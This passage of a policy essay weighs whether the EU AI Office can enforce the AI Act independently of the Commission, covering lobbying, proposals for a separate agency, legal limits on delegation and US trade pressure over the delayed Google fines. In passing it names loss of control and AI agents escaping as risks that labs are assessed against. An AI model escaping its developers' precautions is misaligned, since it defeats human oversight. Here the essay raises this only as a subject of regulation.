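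The European Court of Auditors reported in December 2024 that the Commission still took too long to close its cases against member states. Zenner and Koomen cite this report and suggest that the Commission hesitates for fear of upsetting governments. The delays alone don't prove this, since understaffing and poor organisation can also cause them.

Research on other regulators gives the critics some support. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, in which the formally independent ones had better reputations for enforcement. But other studies found that the benefit disappears when the government keeps control in practice. Ireland's data protection authority is legally independent, yet according to Zenner and Koomen it has never completed an inquiry into Google, and Ireland has appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner. Adding a provision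 like Article 70 for the Office might therefore change very little, though it would be easy to draft.

### One directorate for promotion and enforcement

The 2024 decision that founded the Office gave it the jobs of supporting enforcement of the AI Act and fostering the development and use of trustworthy AI, according to Steptoe's *The EU AI Office is established* (2024). These goals are often compatible, because people are more likely to use AI they can trust, but they conflict when a promising product turns out to be unsafe.

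Suppose the Office's innovation staff have spent a year persuading hospitals to adopt a European model, and the AI Safety unit then finds that its developer did a poor risk assessment. The director who oversees both groups has to send the case up the hierarchy, knowing that it will embarrass the Office's own programme. That conflict could slow the case even if nobody involved is corrupt.

The United States once had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics no longer trusted its judgements on safety.

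The argument for the dual mandate is that both jobs need the same scarce expertise. Officials who fund AI research know the field, and those who investigate companies learn which rules don't work. Bruegel considers what investigators learn valuable for drafting laws, and warns that a separate agency could lose its influence on legislation. Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office and the teams for the DSA and the DMA have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes, even though the Office and the DSA team work in the same directorate-general.

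There is no public evidence that the promotional side of the Office has weakened an enforcement case. The Commission could also easily reduce the conflict between promotion and enforcement by moving the two enforcement units into their own directorate, which would not require changing the AI Act. It probably should, although the same Commissioners would still make the final decisions.

### Proposals for an independent agency

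Some members of the European Parliament wanted a more independent Office from the start. PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook* describes a plan for a body that would stop slightly short of a full EU agency with its own legal personality, funding and staff. It would have been independent but accountable to the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Conservative members had opposed a full agency because of the cost. The final Act put the Office inside the Commission.

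Zenner and Koomen now propose converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The new agency would enforce the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA, and a board of a chair and five full-time members would decide on fines. The Commission would have a seat on the board but no vote. Companies would pay supervisory fees so that the Commission couldn't weaken the agency by cutting its budget. About 140 of the agency's 450 to 500 staff would work on general-purpose models and data processing.

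The plan has a gap because the Commission would still decide which models carry systemic risk. If the Commission wanted to protect a company, it could accept the company's argument that a model above the compute threshold presents no systemic risk. The agency would then have no Article 55 duties to enforce for that model.

The plan would also be harder to adopt than its summary suggests. The summary says there would be "no standalone legislative proposal", but the body of the paper says the agency would need a new founding law, because executive agencies can't enforce rules against private companies. The EU would also have to amend the AI Act and several other laws. National governments would probably resist. According to MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*, several countries, including Italy and Germany, have objected even to giving the existing Office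 more of their own authorities' work.

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, has proposed a similar European Digital Agency that could take over enforcement of the rules on models. Zenner and Koomen note that CERRE's members include several companies that the agency would supervise. Their membership doesn't make the proposal wrong, and it may suggest that some companies would prefer a predictable regulator to a political one.

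Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the DSA but not yet for the AI Act. It argues that AI rules are still changing too quickly, and that the Commission needs its enforcement experts at hand while it revises those rules. The Commission did propose amending the AI Act before all of it applied. Zenner and Koomen answer that the law will be more settled during the EU's next long-term budget, from 2028 to 2034.

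Supporters of an independent agency may be right, but a new agency takes a long time to build. Bruegel expects the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority to need about four years from its establishment to full operation. At that pace, a digital agency founded in 2028 might be ready in 2032. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess the Office's powers and resources by August 2028. By August 2029, the Commission must also assess whether an agency is needed, which means judging whether another body should take over the Commission's own powers.

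Appointments can also make an agency political. In 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's silence over the choice of the EU's data protection supervisor. Critics alleged that the Commission wanted to install one of its own officials in the independent post. Zenner and Koomen would bar serving politicians and senior Commission officials from chairing the agency they propose. This would help, but the Commission would still draw up the shortlist.

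### How much power the EU can delegate

EU case law may limit what such an agency could do. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice annulled decisions on a scrap metal levy because the Commission's predecessor had delegated too much discretion to outside bodies. Under the *Meroni* doctrine, the Commission can delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not broad policy choices.

The Court relaxed the *Meroni* doctrine in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling, which means betting that a share's price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the law set conditions for its use and courts could review each decision. The EU has since given the Anti-Money Laundering Authority the power to fine private companies. But the Court relied on *Meroni* again in 2024, in a case about the failed bank Banco Popular.

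Bruegel thinks an agency for the AI Act would carry less legal risk than one for the DMA, because the Act is mostly a product law and checking products leaves little discretion. This is convincing for Article 53, since anyone can check whether a provider has published a training summary. It's less convincing for Article 55, because the agency would have to decide whether a model's safeguards against sabotage were adequate, which is close to a policy choice, as Bruegel partly concedes.

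The agency's legal position would therefore be weakest in the cases where independence matters most. The EU could strengthen it by writing more precise standards into law, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a risk like loss of control.

### A firewall inside the Commission

A less ambitious reform would protect the investigators and leave the final decision with the Commission. None of the six rival plans that Zenner and Koomen compare does this for the Office. The closest proposal comes from the Robert Schuman Foundation and covers competition cases. Under it, the Commission would investigate but an independent authority would decide.

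The Commission's anti-fraud office, OLAF, is a precedent for an office within the Commission that investigates independently. EU law forbids OLAF's head to take instructions about investigations, and the head can sue the Commission if it threatens that independence.

A similar law could let the Office's director open cases and publish preliminary findings without political approval. The College could still refuse to impose a fine, but the findings would already be public. This would be much quicker than creating an agency and would avoid most of the difficulties with *Meroni*. The College could still leave a finished case undecided, so the law would also need deadlines, as Zenner and Koomen propose for their agency.

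### The case for keeping the Commission in charge

An order to withdraw a popular AI model could disrupt thousands of businesses, so there is a good democratic argument for giving that decision to people whom an elected parliament can remove. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, if that is also a majority of its members. Dismissal would be far out of proportion to a dispute about one model, but the Parliament can also question Commissioners, hold hearings and pass critical resolutions. Zenner and Koomen acknowledge that the agency they propose would create a tension between strong powers and limited political control.

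A decision by the College also carries more weight than one by a technical agency because all the Commissioners share responsibility for it. Neither the company nor a government that objects can dismiss it as the work of a few officials.

The Commission's record in competition law shows that a political body can enforce rules against powerful opponents. In 2019 it blocked a merger between the railway businesses of Siemens and Alstom, although the German and French governments wanted it. In September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's order that Ireland recover €13 billion in tax from Apple and its €2.4 billion fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service. Two years later the General Court upheld the Commission's ban on an online travel platform's purchase of a flight booking agency, according to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026).

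These successes were slow. More than seven years passed between the Google fine and the final judgment, and Zenner and Koomen add that Google reportedly earned the amount of the fine in 14 days. The competition department also had decades of precedent to rely on, while the AI Office has none. The record refutes the claim that Commissioners with other goals can't enforce anything, but it's weaker evidence that they will enforce the rules on time when the other goal is a trade deal.

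### Lobbying over the Code of Practice

Companies had their best chance to influence the Office's work in 2025, while independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice. About 1,000 people and organisations could take part, mostly through written comments and large online meetings. The Commission also invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs who led the drafting.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in *Coded for privileged access* that large technology companies had used this access to weaken the Code. Zenner and Koomen cite the report when they warn about regulators' reliance on outside experts with undisclosed ties to the companies. It is reasonable to ask providers technical questions in workshops, because they have to carry out the Code and know best which tests are feasible, but that doesn't justify giving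 critics less opportunity to answer.

The critics' best example was the March 2025 draft of the Code, which made it optional for providers to consider some risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this rewrote what they had agreed. The final Code partly fixed this. It requires signatories always to assess four risks (chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation) and to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

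In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, and the duties began to apply the following month. Meta refused to sign the Code within weeks of the companies' request.

A code can have too much paperwork and too few safeguards at the same time, so complaints from both sides don't prove that the Commission found the right balance. It's also unclear from the changes between drafts who persuaded the chairs to make them. The episode shows that companies had better access than their critics, but not that the Office, which didn't write the text itself, would go easy on a company in an enforcement case.

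According to Zenner and Koomen, the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, an increase of 56%. The five largest American platforms together had more than one meeting a day with the Commission. Bruegel cites a study of American banks in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. That figure doesn't apply to AI companies in Brussels, but the finding is a reason to publish every meeting.

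### Supervision by dialogue

The Office prefers to talk to companies before it uses its formal powers. When those powers took effect, a Commission official told Soares that it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Christoph notes that companies that signed the Code can expect more trust from the Commission, and the others more requests for information.

This rewards cooperation, which is sensible, but an official who relies on a company's engineers to explain their tests will find it awkward to accuse the company of negligence a month later. The company knows this and can offer help to make such an accusation less likely.

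The available evidence is mildly reassuring. The Office's close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't stop it from sending them formal requests. The Commission has also combined dialogue with fines under other laws. It fined Google in July 2026 after Google had proposed changes to its search results in what the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls "a constructive dialogue".

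A separate agency wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still need explanations from the same engineers. Publishing short summaries of each dialogue, which the Commission doesn't do now, would help more. For example, if a company promised to change how it tests its agents, the Office could publish the promise and later report whether the company had kept it.

### American threats over digital rules

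The Trump administration regards the EU's digital laws as a trade barrier aimed at American companies. The Commission denies this and can point to its action against Temu, a Chinese shopping platform. Soares (2026), in *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny*, reports that the Commission fined Temu €200 million under the DSA in May 2026 and accused it of further breaches in November. Still, most of the companies under the DMA and most of the leading AI developers are American, so even a neutral regulator would mostly fine American companies.

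The US government has put pressure on the EU in several ways:

- In August 2025 Trump threatened sanctions against EU officials who enforce the DSA, according to Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025).
- That December the US trade office named nine European companies, including SAP, Siemens and Spotify, as possible targets for fees or restrictions (TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*).
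- The same month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former Commissioner who had championed the DSA.
- In October 2026 the administration repeated that it wouldn't lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

The Commission condemned the visa bans and said it would defend its right to regulate. Breton had left the Commission in 2024, so banning him couldn't affect a current case. But officials who handle such cases now could easily imagine being banned too.

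The Commission has also been willing to discuss its rules with the US. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying in April that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". Talks between governments about a law are normal, but they become a problem if governments start using them to settle what happens to particular companies. The Commission hasn't published enough about these talks to rule that out.

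The US government has objected to the AI rules as well. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code anyway. The Digital Omnibus later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which affect many European firms, but not the rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had mainly wanted to please the US government, it would have postponed the rules for general-purpose models instead.

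### Two delayed fines

Two cases against Google are the best test of whether pressure works. In the first, a competition case about advertising technology, the Commission had planned to fine Google on 1 September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025), the Commission paused the plan because senior figures feared that Trump would derail a trade deal. Bertuzzi reported that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had opposed the fine and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's team had then shelved it.

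These reports rely partly on unnamed sources, but they agree on the main point and describe exactly the conflict that critics fear. The delay they describe was very short. By 5 September the Commission had fined Google $3.5 billion, and Trump was threatening a trade investigation (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). *Blackmail or realpolitik?* (Di Sario, 2025) reports that some analysts had defended the pause as good strategy. The outcry over the delay may also have helped to end it.

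The second case is less clear. On 25 March 2024 the Commission opened DMA investigations into Google Search and Google's app store. It opened cases against Apple and Meta the same day, and fined them €500 million and €200 million respectively about 13 months later. Google's fine took 28 months, although regulators had said they meant to finish such cases in about a year, according to PYMNTS.

The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the competition department had scheduled a fine on Google for March 2026 and that von der Leyen had personally postponed it. In May, 34 organisations protested to her in a letter reproduced by Check My Ads (2026), though they acknowledged that the Commission had not confirmed the decision. Zenner and Koomen present von der Leyen's intervention as a fact, but it is better treated as an allegation. The allegation is credible because the Austrian newspaper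 Der Standard also reported it from its own sources, according to PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess* (2026).

The European Parliament also called for timely enforcement of the Digital Markets Act in a resolution. Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act* quotes a draft that expressed concern about political pressure from other countries. The Parliament was holding the Commission to account, but it could only urge the Commission to act.

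On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million, of which €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million was for its app store rules. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the fine came a day before new American tariffs were expected to start, and despite Greer's warning to the EU to stop penalising American technology companies. Trump responded by promising an investigation and a "substantial TARIFF", according to Mason in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*.

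Pressure may still have reduced the fine. The Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’* (2026) relays Handelsblatt's claim that the original plan was for a fine "in the single digit billions". The reduction was small if that meant €1 billion, but more than four-fifths if it meant €5 billion. An EU official put the final fine at 0.22% of Google's annual revenue, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*, whereas the DMA allows up to 10%. But Google had begun to fix the problem, which is a reasonable ground for a lower fine.

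In response to the fine and the accompanying order, Google changed its search results in September so that they no longer favoured its other services, according to etailment. It is less clear whether the threatened retaliation took place. In late November the US trade office proposed a 15% tariff on European goods, but it cited industrial overcapacity as the reason and kept to the ceiling in the existing trade deal (Frankl, 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*).

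Pressure therefore didn't stop the Commission from issuing either fine, but it almost certainly delayed the first by a few days and may well have delayed the second by months. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, takes a similar view in IEP Bocconi's *Alberto Alemanno* (2026). He thinks Trump's return had a "chilling effect" on the Commission's enforcement departments but rejects the claim that the EU has failed to enforce its rules.

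### Whether an agency would resist threats better

Bruegel uses a simple game to show why an independent agency might discourage threats. The EU gains *B* if it enforces its rules, and the United States loses *L*. If the United States responds with tariffs, the trade war costs them *D*(EU) and *D*(US). Bruegel assumes that *B* is greater than *L*, and that a trade war costs the EU more than enforcement gains it. With *B* = 3, *L* = 2, *D*(EU) = 5 and *D*(US) = 4, the results are:

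| | US imposes tariffs | US doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| EU doesn't enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU enforces the rules because it does better by enforcing, whatever the United States does. The United States imposes no tariffs because they would only add to its losses. But if the United States commits to imposing tariffs whenever the EU enforces, the EU's payoff is −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives in.

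An independent agency would enforce the rules despite the threat of tariffs, because the Commission could no longer stop it. The United States would then have no reason to impose the tariffs, since they would not prevent enforcement and would lower its own payoff from −2 to −6.

The argument depends on tariffs hurting the country that imposes them. If an American president values the revenue or the show of strength enough that imposing tariffs is a net gain of 1, *D*(US) becomes −1. The United States then gets −1 with tariffs instead of −2 without them, so it retaliates even against an agency that nobody can influence. It might also use tariffs to pressure EU lawmakers, who could still amend the rules or abolish the agency.

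Britain's experience also suggests that independence doesn't prevent threats. Bruegel reports that the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom in January 2026 after Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating X. The British government couldn't have stopped the investigation because Ofcom is independent. An independent agency would probably make it harder for the EU to give in to such threats, but Europeans would still have to pay the tariffs.

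### Why AI cases may be different

The Google cases are an imperfect guide to what the Commission would do with an AI company. Journalists noticed the delays because the Commission had finished its investigations and apparently set dates for the fines. The Office has no such case yet. If officials put off a request for information or decided not to test a model because of a trade negotiation, there might be no missed deadline for anyone to notice. There is also no normal length for an AI case. Under the DSA, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, so a long wait need not be political.

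The evidence in an AI case would also be more open to dispute. Anyone can see Google's own hotel results at the top of a search page, but experts would have to judge whether a laboratory took enough precautions against its agents escaping. A Commissioner who wanted a delay could plausibly ask for another test, and that request would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary scientific caution.

Europe also depends on AI companies in a way not reflected in the Google cases. Access to Claude Mythos, for example, required the agreement of both Anthropic and the US government. The ability to withhold a defensive tool gives the US government leverage beyond tariffs, and it gives the company leverage too. A regulator preparing to fine Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether the fine would affect ENISA's access to the company's next model.

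On the other hand, fear of an accident could make the Commission bolder about AI than about search results. A Commissioner would find it much harder to defend delaying action against a model that later shut down hospitals than delaying a fine over hotel listings.

Nobody has documented political interference in an AI Act case. The Office sent its first requests for information to American companies a month after Trump's threats over the Google fine, but this is weak evidence of independence, because such requests burden companies little and give a foreign government little reason to retaliate. The Office's independence will only really be tested when the College of Commissioners has to decide whether to fine an American AI company during a trade dispute.
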